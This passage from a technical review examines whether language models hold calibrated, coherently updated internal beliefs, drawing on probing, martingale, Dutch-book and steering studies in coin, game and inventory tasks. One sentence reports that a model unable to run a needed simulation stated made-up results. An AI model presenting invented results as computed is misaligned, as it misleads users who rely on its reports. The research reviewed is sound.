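Srey and colleagues report these transfer results mainly as AUROC, which does not measure calibration, but a fall in AUROC often implies a loss of calibration. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for half the answers and 0.1 for the other half. If it is calibrated, its AUROC is 0.9, counting ties as half. On a new subject it still returns 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, but its AUROC falls to 0.7. If mistakes are equally common in both halves, only 70 per cent of the answers it scores 0.9 are right. A probe that ranks answers less well can stay calibrated only if its readouts also move towards the middle.

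In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on all seven sets together and applied them to single claims from longer texts that the models had written about subjects such as people, books and cities. Some probes still separated true claims from false ones to a useful degree, but performance was modest, varied by model and subject, and was close to chance for several combinations. This is weak support for a single scale of confidence that a linear probe can measure everywhere. Such a scale could still exist, because a probe fitted to one part of a curve can be wrong on another, as with Llama's means.

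Srey and colleagues passed the claims through a different model from the one that wrote them, and read that model's activations instead. They conclude that an uncertainty probe need not use the model that wrote the text. This would help with checking models whose activations are secret. But if another model's activations work about as well, the probe may be detecting that a claim is implausible or its subject obscure, which any model trained on enough text could represent, rather than the writing model's own uncertainty. To show that the uncertainty belongs to the model that wrote the claim, a researcher should pick questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, and check whether each model's readouts predict its own mistakes.

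### Probes that can abstain

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) points out that a probe readout of 0.5 might mean the model is unsure, or only that the probe can't separate true from false at that layer. Even if the model is unsure, its uncertainty could be of two kinds. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a probability of 0.5, but the first is far less uncertain about the coin's bias. A filter's variance can represent this difference, but a probe trained on true and false labels returns only one number.

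Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third label, "neither", for statements about things that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. Their probe combines three classifiers, one for each label, and examines every token instead of just the last. They also use conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. A separate batch of labeled examples determines how large the sets must be to contain the right label with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. A set with several labels indicates more uncertainty than a set with one.

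The study covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about the invented cities as true or false, even when conformal prediction let them abstain. The three-way probe did much better and generalized better to new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so weak support for a statement may look different from support for its negation.

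Conformal prediction's guarantee also comes from the labels. It holds for statements drawn in the same way as the labeled batch, so it no longer applies when the subject changes. The three-way probe transfers better, and this is stronger evidence that the models themselves represent something like ignorance.

The probe could be detecting unfamiliar words instead of ignorance, because invented names are strange strings of letters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that invented statements are only stand-ins for ignorance, and suggest trying facts from after a model's training. Obscure facts would also help test this. Their dataset labels "The city of Mâcon is located in France" as true, but a model that has never learned where Mâcon is ought to be in the "neither" state. If the third class measures ignorance, it should pick out the real places that the model gets wrong.

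### An architecture with an explicit variance

*Kalman Linear Attention*, the design for a language-model layer that works as a Kalman filter, avoids the search entirely. For each of its hidden quantities, the layer stores a mean and a precision λ, which is 1 divided by the variance. When a token arrives, *Kalman Linear Attention* updates the precision as follows:

new λ = λ / (a² + pλ) + k²Λ

Here a controls how quickly old information decays, p is the process noise, k is how strongly the token bears on the hidden quantity, and Λ is the precision that the layer assigns to the token. The first term is the prediction step and the second adds the new evidence. With a, k and Λ all equal to 1 and p = 0.2, this reproduces the earlier worked example, where the second measurement raised the precision from 1.25 to 2. After many tokens the precision levels off at about 2.8. If p were zero, it would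 keep rising by 1 with every token, as in the earlier filter with no process noise.

The layer computes k and Λ from each token, so it can learn that some tokens are more informative than others. But as in a plain Kalman filter, the innovation does not affect the precision for given values of k and Λ. This formula alone therefore could not produce the widening that Llama showed after the switch from 300 to 700. A later layer, whose inputs already reflect the context, might still learn to assign a low Λ to surprising tokens.

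The layer passes only its mean to the next part of the network. The precision has an indirect effect, because it determines how much each token changes the mean. The designers tried two training losses. One uses the mean alone, and the other draws samples from the layer's posterior, which gives the variances a training signal of their own. The designers don't claim that the resulting variances are calibrated, and they leave applications such as detecting false answers to future work.

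Testing the calibration would be hard because nobody knows what the hidden quantities stand for. A quantity created in training has no true value to compare with the estimate, so NEES can't be computed. NIS could be, since the layer contains a prediction for each token's value and the precisions needed to judge the error, but training a network to predict the next token doesn't push the average NIS toward 1. A researcher could get around this with the number sequences by training a model with these layers on lists of numbers, finding the hidden quantities that follow the mean, and checking whether the variances the layer gives them match its actual errors.

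## Whether confidence moves coherently with evidence

A program that ignores the radar and always reports the middle of the route can be perfectly calibrated, though it never updates. Two tests of coherent updating follow from Bayes' rule, and only one requires knowing how strong the evidence is.

### Two tests from Bayes' rule

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the present credence in H is 0.6, then after E it should be

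0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8

In log-odds this is an addition:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln(P(E if H) / P(E if not H))

The odds go from 1.5 to 4, so their logarithm rises by 0.98, from 0.41 to 1.39. That rise is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.3, and doesn't depend on the starting credence. The same evidence should take a credence of 0.1 to 0.23 and one of 0.9 to 0.96. A researcher who knows the two likelihoods can therefore check an update from any starting credence.

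The second test concerns the moment before the evidence arrives. If E fails to appear, the credence should fall to 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. The probability that E will appear is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the expected later credence is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

which is the present credence. (The two sums look identical only because of the numbers chosen here, where the later credences happen to equal the likelihoods. The result holds for any numbers.) Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise your credence on balance, you already have a reason to raise it today. Someone whose credence in H reliably went from 0.6 to 0.7 overnight would sell a one-dollar bet on H for 60 cents and buy it back for 70.

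The property holds for probabilities but not for their log-odds, whose expected change in this example is 0.6 × 0.98 − 0.4 × 1.25, or about +0.09. It also applies only to a fixed proposition. The estimate of an aircraft's current position changes predictably as the aircraft moves, but the estimate of where it will be at noon should not change predictably.

Testing whether changes in credence are predictable is close to the whiteness test for innovations. When a Kalman filter tracks a stationary target, each change in its mean is the gain times the innovation, so the changes are unpredictable if the innovations are. If the gain is too small, the changes become predictable, and the same happens when a credence moves too little. Suppose E has probability 0.6, and a reasoner's credence in H moves only half as far as Bayes' rule requires, from 0.6 to 0.7 after E and to 0.45 without it. The average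 after one step is still 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, so a test of one step detects nothing. But H is true in 80 per cent of the cases where this reasoner is at 0.7. Favourable evidence will therefore turn up more often than the reasoner expects, and a second half-sized step will raise the credence again on average, to about 0.71. A credence that never moves passes every version of the test, because its average change is always zero.

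### Updates compared with the model's own likelihoods

Nobody can supply the likelihoods for ordinary text, so Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took them from the language model itself. One of their prompts mentions a conversation about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The ratio of the probabilities the model gives to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" is the prior odds. Adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" before "My favourite author is" gives the posterior odds. For the likelihood ratio, the researchers measured the probability of the sentence about social observers when it followed "My favourite author is Jane Austen", then did the same with Shakespeare. Comparing two authors at a time meant they did not have to list every possible author.

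The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected change in a model's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed change, over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. The models tested came from five families, and all were pre-trained text predictors with no more than about 15 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Updates in the expected direction | Coefficient | Slope |
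|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 64.4% | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 67.9% | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 73.8% | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 74.7% | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 74.3% | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 75.8% | 0.743 | 0.482 |

The coefficient was positive for every model. Within each family, it rose with model size, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906.

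However, a correlation does not measure whether a model's updates are large enough. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would get a perfect coefficient of 1, although evidence that should take it from 0.6 to 0.8 would take it only to 0.62. The slope of observed on expected updates would be 0.1 for that model and 1 for a Bayesian. In the models that Imran and colleagues list, it was between 0.295 and 0.482. At the larger Llama's slope, the same evidence would raise a credence of 0.6 to about 0.7. In the GPT-2 family, the larger model had the higher coefficient but the lower slope.

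As an alternative, Imran and colleagues tried averaging the squared difference between expected and observed updates, but found that this rewards uninformative models. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, so it would have no error.

Noise in the expected updates also lowers the slope. The larger Llama's updates had about 62 per cent of the spread they should have had (its slope divided by its correlation coefficient, 0.457/0.739), a smaller shortfall than the slope suggests. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes where the evidence sentences were less probable, so part of the apparent under-updating may come from estimating likelihoods on long, unlikely sentences.

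A deeper problem with reading the slope as incoherence is that a perfect predictor of text could fail the test. The test compares two texts that contain the same sentences in opposite orders. People who have just named Jane Austen may go on to say different things from people who are leading up to naming her, and a perfect predictor would reproduce that difference. The coefficient measures output probabilities, so the results support the conclusion that larger models' predictions of text fit together more like a Bayesian's. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether such probabilities reflect the states that would guide a model's actions.

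*BASIL* (2025) makes a similar comparison with stated credences. It asks a model for its probabilities before and after some evidence, and compares the later probabilities with those that Bayes' rule derives from the earlier ones. This could help separate flattery from a genuine change of mind, since it estimates how far a user's opinion should have moved the model. *BASIL* explicitly does not assume that the stated probabilities match anything inside the model.

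### Predictable changes

The martingale test does not use likelihoods. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied it to models that learn from examples in a prompt. They showed each model 50 results from a biased coin and let it generate more, adding each new result to the prompt. Because the generated results add no information about the coin, the share of heads at a later generated position, averaged over many continuations, should equal the share at the first.

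When the models generated 25 results, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when they generated 100. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucination" because a model changes its predictions based only on results it generated itself. They acknowledge that small errors add up over a long continuation. A 1 per cent chance of error at each step becomes a 22 per cent chance of at least one error over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100.

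They conclude that this kind of learning is not Bayesian, which is right if "Bayesian" means updating on the assumption that the coin never changes. An observer who suspected that someone might swap the biased coin for a fair one would expect later results to be closer to half heads, and would fail the test while obeying Bayes' rule exactly. Llama-3.2-1B adapted quickly when the mean of its numbers switched from 300 to 700, which suggests that language models do allow for such changes. Since the test uses sampled outputs, it can't determine which assumption, if any, the activations encode. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) keeps the martingale requirement but drops the assumption that order is irrelevant. It applies the requirement to the sequence of a model's own answers to a question. If the answers meet it, the predictions must eventually settle, and the paper treats the limit as the model's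 final belief.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift in written reasoning. They gave six models questions of three kinds: forecasts from prediction sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned in writing, alone or in debate with a copy of themselves. Another model, GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and gave each step a number between 0 and 1 for how much confidence it expressed. The researchers fitted a line to the results:

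change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence

The Martingale Score is β₁, which should be zero. With a score of 0.1, credences that start at 0.8 rise by 0.06 more, on average, than credences that start at 0.2. A positive score means opinions tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.103 on ChangeMyView, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.037 on forecasts. These scores cover a single step of reasoning, so the drift over a whole argument may be larger. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only slightly, from 0.075 without instructions to 0.072.

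In forecasting, combinations with drift scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With no drift, models did slightly better than they would have by answering 0.5 to every question, and with a drift score of about 0.04 they did worse. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper reviews. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth. That is plausible, but forecasting remains the only subject where drift was clearly associated with inaccuracy. The comparison is impossible on ChangeMyView, where drift was largest, because its questions have no agreed answers.

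Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge overestimates the confidence in an early step, its next reading will probably be lower, which pushes the score below zero. The judge's readings also correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with the ratings two people gave to small samples.

A better alternative explanation for a positive score is that the model starts out too hesitant. If it first writes "probably" when its information already warrants "almost certainly", and its reasoning corrects this, credences above one half will rise, those below will fall, and the final answers will be better. The forecasting results count against this explanation, but they don't exclude it for the other subjects. The score also has a blind spot like that of the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. If every credence rose by 0.1 whatever its starting value, β₁ would be zero, so the average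 change needs reporting too.

He and colleagues state that they measure expressed belief. A probe could in principle replace the judge, but the model may have no running internal credence for it to read. The blog post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes probes trained on the activations of Gemma-3 27B as it reasoned through 500 two-option questions. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. The probes did little better than chance until the last 40 tokens, and they matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The author thinks the model uses its written reasoning as a scratchpad and computes the answer at the end. The probes also read one token at a time and were trained on only 500 questions, so they could have missed an estimate spread over many tokens. But if the author is right, the drift that He and colleagues found is only in the text, because the model has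 no running internal credence.

### How much evidence a credence is worth

If every bias of a coin was equally likely beforehand, an observer who has seen k heads in n tosses should give the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 in 40, but one more head raises it to 0.6 in the first case and only to 0.51 in the second. In a Kalman filter, the gain determines how far each new observation moves the estimate.

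Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the equivalent in language models. They gave a model some evidence about a coin, followed it with 16 new tosses of which 25 or 75 per cent were heads, and fitted

final estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

The weight of the old belief is 16 × a/S, which is the number of new tosses that would count as much as the old belief. For a Bayesian who had seen 64 tosses, a would be 64/82 and S would be 16/82, so the weight would be 64.

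A list of the results of 64 coin tosses and a statement of how many were heads provide the same evidence, so a model should give each a weight of 64 tosses. Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the list a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the statement between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, it gave both forms a weight of between 58 and 67. Its answer followed the written count even when it had miscounted.

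Li and colleagues read the estimates from output probabilities for six of the models and sampled answers from the three largest. They also computed the average difference between activations for records with 75 per cent heads and records with 25 per cent, and added it to the activations for another record. The model then gave the answer it would have given after different evidence. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses erased this change, while a passage of the same length about a town library did not. The edit had changed the answer but given it almost no weight against new evidence. The change lasted longer in Qwen3.8-27B, where three out of four layers carry a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens.

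Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the text. This fits the earlier signs that transformers recalculate instead of keeping a running estimate. It also means that even if a probe returned exactly the right credence at one moment, a researcher would still not know how the model will respond to the next piece of evidence.

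### Updates against a known posterior

The tests so far mostly compare a model with itself, and a model can be self-consistent while misjudging the strength of evidence. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used some tasks where the correct posterior is known. They asked seven chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions as evidence arrived and read the probabilities of the option letters. They rotated the options and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a particular letter.

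In one task, models saw 100 flips of a coin, one per turn, and had to predict the next. All the models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to one half, and the larger models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for a coin that came up heads 25 or 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers put all the flips into a single prompt, some of the smaller models gave visibly different estimates from the same evidence.

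This result and the low slopes that Imran and colleagues found come from studies that measured different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that chat training makes models go from updating too little to updating too much. Samanta and colleagues told their models to predict the next flip and to reply only with A or B. If a coin favours heads, however slightly, always answering "heads" is the way to be right most often. A probability of 0.98 on the letter for heads may therefore reflect a decision about what to answer, and the model's estimate of the coin's chance of heads could still be 0.75.

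In another task, the model read 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, each described by its average rating for every film. It had to identify the user's type and predict their rating of another film. The table shows the average distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| | Llama 3B | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 32B |
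|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of user | 61.4 | 45.4 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
| Rating of the new film | 28.1 | 53.0 | 36.7 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at inferring the type but worse at predicting the rating, even though the rating depends on the type. The rating comparison may be partly unfair to them, because the Bayesian reference was given the spread of each type's ratings and the models were given only the averages. A model that confidently predicted the average would therefore be far from the reference. But stating the inferred type in the prompt improved some models' predictions, which suggests they had not been using it fully.

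A similar gap appeared in medical triage, where the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.8 to the correct description of how a patient reported symptoms (exaggerating them, for example, or playing them down) but didn't reliably correct for it. Even with patients who reported accurately, models classified between 54 and 95 per cent of urgent cases as emergencies. Samanta and colleagues had no exact posterior for this task. They describe their measurements as elicited distributions "rather than a direct readout of internal belief".

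Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first tested whether models' stated probabilities are coherent enough to compare with a posterior. They used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55 per cent chance that someone else would. At those prices it would pay $1.05 for two bets that together return exactly $1. It also gave Nvidia's shares an 80 per cent chance of closing below $150 at some point in 2026 and a 90 per cent chance of closing below $140, although the second can't happen without the first. In a third kind of test, rewording the question changed the probability from 3 per cent for at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan to 10 per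 cent for a death toll in four figures.

Across separate chats, almost every combination of model and test produced such failures in more than half the cases. Within a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a lasting representation that separate chats could share.

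Both figures should be discounted somewhat. The test counted any discrepancy as a failure, however small, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so a model whose answers varied by a few points around coherent values would often fail. Within a chat, a model that has just written 0.35 can answer the opposite question by subtracting that number from 1, which shows a grasp of the rules of probability but not that one stored credence produced both answers.

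Filbry and colleagues tested updating by inventing families of proteins and giving models the prior, the exact likelihoods and the results of experiments. In one example, two proteins had equal priors, and the correct posteriors after one measurement were 0.967 and 0.033. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It favoured the right protein, but the log-odds between the two moved by 0.6 instead of 3.4, about a sixth as far as they should have. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer, and in its written work it calculated each likelihood and applied Bayes' rule.

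A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up results, including a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a proper simulation that gave 0.266.

These stated credences leave little doubt that a capable model can update as Bayes' rule requires when the problem supplies the likelihoods and the model can write out a calculation or a program. But the updating is then done by the model and its written work together. Similarly, an accountant who computes a posterior in a spreadsheet may have unaided hunches that are no better than before. The answers given without reasoning are more relevant to internal belief, and they were poor for all five models tested. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* likewise found that Qwen3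 models playing Twenty Questions struggled to raise the probability of the true answer as the clues came in, until fine-tuning taught them to.

### Updates in the activations

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for updates inside the model. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The hidden quantity is how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time, and the researchers could compute the correct posterior over it. They compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B: the original, one trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, and one trained on the users' true choices.

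Linear probes recovered the posterior from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately from the one trained on the Bayesian's recommendations. They recovered almost nothing from the original. To study updating, the researchers trained a probe to predict the change in the correct posterior from the change in activation between one round's feedback and the next. Its predictions correlated with the true changes at 0.59 in the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations and at 0.53 in the other trained version.

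The change in activations therefore carries information about the correct update, at least in a model trained for the task. But 0.59 is again a correlation, which doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. Reporting the slope would not be enough here, because the probe learned from the correct updates, so the size of its predictions comes from the labels, just as a fitted probe's calibration does. A stricter test would train a probe to read the posterior in one round, apply it unchanged in the others, and check whether its readouts move as far as they should. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the model's choices were no closer to the ideal where the probe recovered the belief more accurately, so it remains unclear whether the model was using what the probe read.

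*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to readouts from probes during games. Internal updates followed Bayes' rule more closely than stated updates in the early rounds, but less closely as play went on.

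## Whether the internal estimate guides what the model does

A radar station that follows an aircraft uses one program, the filter, to estimate the aircraft's position and another, the controller, to turn the dish toward that estimate. Engineers can design the two separately. Control theorists have proved that this doesn't worsen performance when the equations are linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty grows with the square of the error, because the best controller then uses the filter's mean as if it were the true position. The separation also makes faults easy to locate. If the dish points the wrong way while the filter's estimate is right, the fault is in the controller.

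Suppose someone unplugs the cable between the filter and the dish. The filter's average NEES is still about 1, so by the engineers' tests its belief about the aircraft is as good as ever. The estimate no longer guides the dish, which counts against calling it a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But disconnection alone doesn't rule out belief, because a paralysed person still has beliefs, and they would guide her if she could move. The disconnected filter also still uses its estimate, since it starts each prediction from the last posterior.

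A probe may find a pattern in a language model that no part of the model uses. So when a model seems to hold an accurate estimate but acts as if it didn't, it may be using the estimate badly, as a poor controller would, or not using it at all. Only the second explanation gives us a reason to deny that the estimate is a belief.

### Good diagnoses and bad orders

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures estimation and control separately. In its simulation, a language model manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion, show only through noisy symptoms. Each week the model places an order and writes down what it thinks is happening. For comparison, an exact Bayes filter receives the same symptoms, and a planner chooses orders by simulating about 200 futures from the filter's posterior. A model that matches the planner's costs scores 1, and one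 that does no better than a rule that ignores the symptoms scores 0.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden failures, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two that scored below zero named failures slightly faster than the other two and ran out of stock least often in weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their written reasoning suggests that they paid more for protection than it was worth. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar gap in a simpler gambling task. The model identified the best option in its written working 89 per cent of the time but still tended to pick from the options it had already tried.

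Deb and Krishnan attribute the problem to a gap between a correct stated belief and the action it calls for, but some of the problem could still be in the belief. "The port is congested" does not give a posterior over how long the congestion will last, and the right order depends on that. The Bayes filter also had the exact probabilities of each change, while the models had only a description in words. A model that suspected trouble too readily would detect failures quickly but overspend on protection because of an error in estimation.

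### Three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked for the estimate inside the model. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three games with hidden information. The first and simplest is a matrix game, in which two players repeatedly choose A or B and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer from past moves. The second is a three-player form of poker in which each player gets one private card from a deck of 20. In the third, The Chameleon, four players each say one word related to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

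The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden quantities from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model for these quantities directly.

| Game | Hidden quantity | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | The opponent's probabilities | Probe |
| Matrix game | The equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone | Probe |
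| Poker | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Verbal report |

For the last row, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words instead of training a probe, which may explain the exception. The comparisons in the other four rows somewhat favour the probes. For example, a probe for the matrix games learned from about 2,600 games with the answers supplied, while the model had to report its estimate without such training.

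A probe with that much help might be computing the answer itself from a record of past moves. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model directly on the payoffs and moves in the prompt, without any activations. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's probabilities, which are close to a simple count of past moves. But it did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent belonged to, while the probe did much better on both. Neither is a linear function of what the prompt contains, so Llama, the model they used for this check, must have done some of the computation. In all three models, the opponent's type was also almost unreadable in the early layers and much easier to read in later ones.

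### Updating over a long game

The probes also show how the estimate changes from round to round. Here the prompt described two possible types of opponent, so the researchers could calculate how far each move should shift the log-odds between them. The readouts followed Bayes' rule more closely than the verbal reports at first, but this lead did not last. The readouts' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two. In the matrix games, the slope for Llama was about 1 in early rounds and dropped below 1 later, so its readout still moved in the right direction but less than Bayes' rule required.

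The decline could belong to the probe. In one of the prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A should therefore add ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.81 to the log-odds of the second type, and each B should subtract 0.67, as much in round 20 as in round 1. After n rounds, if s is the share of A's, the correct log-odds (starting from even odds) are

n × (1.48s − 0.67)

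Suppose the activations record s. One more move changes s by only about 1/n, so a readout that depends on s alone will change less and less as n grows. Even if the activations also record n, a single linear probe used for every round can't multiply s by n. The slope would then fall even though the model had all the information it needed.

Sobotka and colleagues did not test this directly, but their appendix contains evidence that the probe is not the only cause of the loss of coherence. Verbal reports, which involve no probe, also lose coherence. So do the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first and declined more slowly. A model would show both declines if it retained the share of A's but not how much evidence that share was based on. Li and colleagues found roughly this with coin tosses.

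### How much of the bad play involves the estimate

For 1,000 matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action would have the highest expected payoff if the probe's readout of the opponent's probabilities was right. Always playing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's play closed 34.4 per cent of the gap between random choice and the best possible play, and acting on the readout would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

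The models evidently played badly, but much of this has nothing to do with their beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In one published prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a player who knows nothing about the opponent should still choose B. Acting on the readout would have helped in about 95 per cent of games, so in at least 45 per cent of games it would have helped even though the opponent's probabilities made no difference to which action was better.

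One cause is a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, and much less when it was labelled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still favoured A. This is a fault in the controller, the part of a system that chooses actions. The prompt also warned that players might adapt their strategies, which can make it sensible to pass up a payoff now, though these opponents never adapted. Playing the best response to its own stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5 per cent of two-action games and 28.1 per cent of three-action games.

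Sometimes the models seem to have acted without using the estimate. The probes identified the opponent's type least accurately when the prompt described the two types only by their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best action 94 per cent of the time in that case and Qwen3 86 per cent, both higher than when the probes identified the type most accurately.

Sobotka and colleagues anticipate the objection that a probe trained on the true answer may extract information the model never uses. They define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear readout recovers at the point of choice, so they count unused information as part of the gap they set out to measure. They add that every transformer component that reads the activations begins with a linear map, so it could access the information the probe recovers. Their definition is a reasonable way to measure wasted information, and they say they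 don't mean belief in the philosophers' sense. But it doesn't settle whether the estimate is a belief, since the model may not use all the information its components can access.

There is some evidence that Llama uses its estimate of the opponent's type. The type suddenly becomes readable around layer 30, and the upcoming action becomes easier to predict in layers 35 to 40, as we would expect if the estimate helped determine the action. To get more direct evidence, the researchers had to change the estimate.

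### Steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights, scaled up, to push the model toward believing that it faced a different opponent. They then checked whether its play moved closer to how it played when it actually faced such an opponent. In the matrix games, it did so in about 70 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50. The results were close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the models in The Chameleon, where the direction came from the untrained readout. So the estimate probably has some influence on play in the matrix games, but the number of trials in which play moved closer doesn't measure how much.

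A weak effect may also mean that the researchers pushed in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first holding the model's estimate plus some noise and the second holding the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). If later layers read only the first entry, the half of the push that goes into the second does nothing. A real probe can use thousands of entries to cancel noise, and most of a push along its direction might be wasted this way.

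Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the best direction for detecting a concept was never the best for changing it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average activations. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions that strongly affect later layers. With this restriction, the median improvement in steering ranged from 17 per cent in Llama to 118 per cent in Gemma, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Steering with a probe's unrestricted weights, as in the games, may therefore understate how much the model uses its estimate.

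Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that truth directions from different methods differ in how much they affect a model's output, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) recounts. That paper tested seven ways of choosing a direction for whether an answer would be correct, and all the steering changed the model's outputs without improving them as intended. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe read the truth perfectly in a setting where the model never answered truthfully, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no orderly effect on the answers. Such results are weak evidence that a model ignores what it represents, since a better direction or a larger push might have worked.

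### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A large steering effect can also mislead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They shifted the model's activations along a direction meant to represent confidence. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest shift toward low confidence and on 7.0 per cent under the strongest shift toward high confidence.

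The researchers found this direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where it did so only slightly. The direction may just represent answering rather than abstaining, in which case adding it changes whether the model answers without changing any estimate of being right. The researchers attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But this confidence is a rescaled version of the model's probability of choosing each option, so the shift is nearly the same as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A direction taken from the same questions without the fifth option would be a better test.

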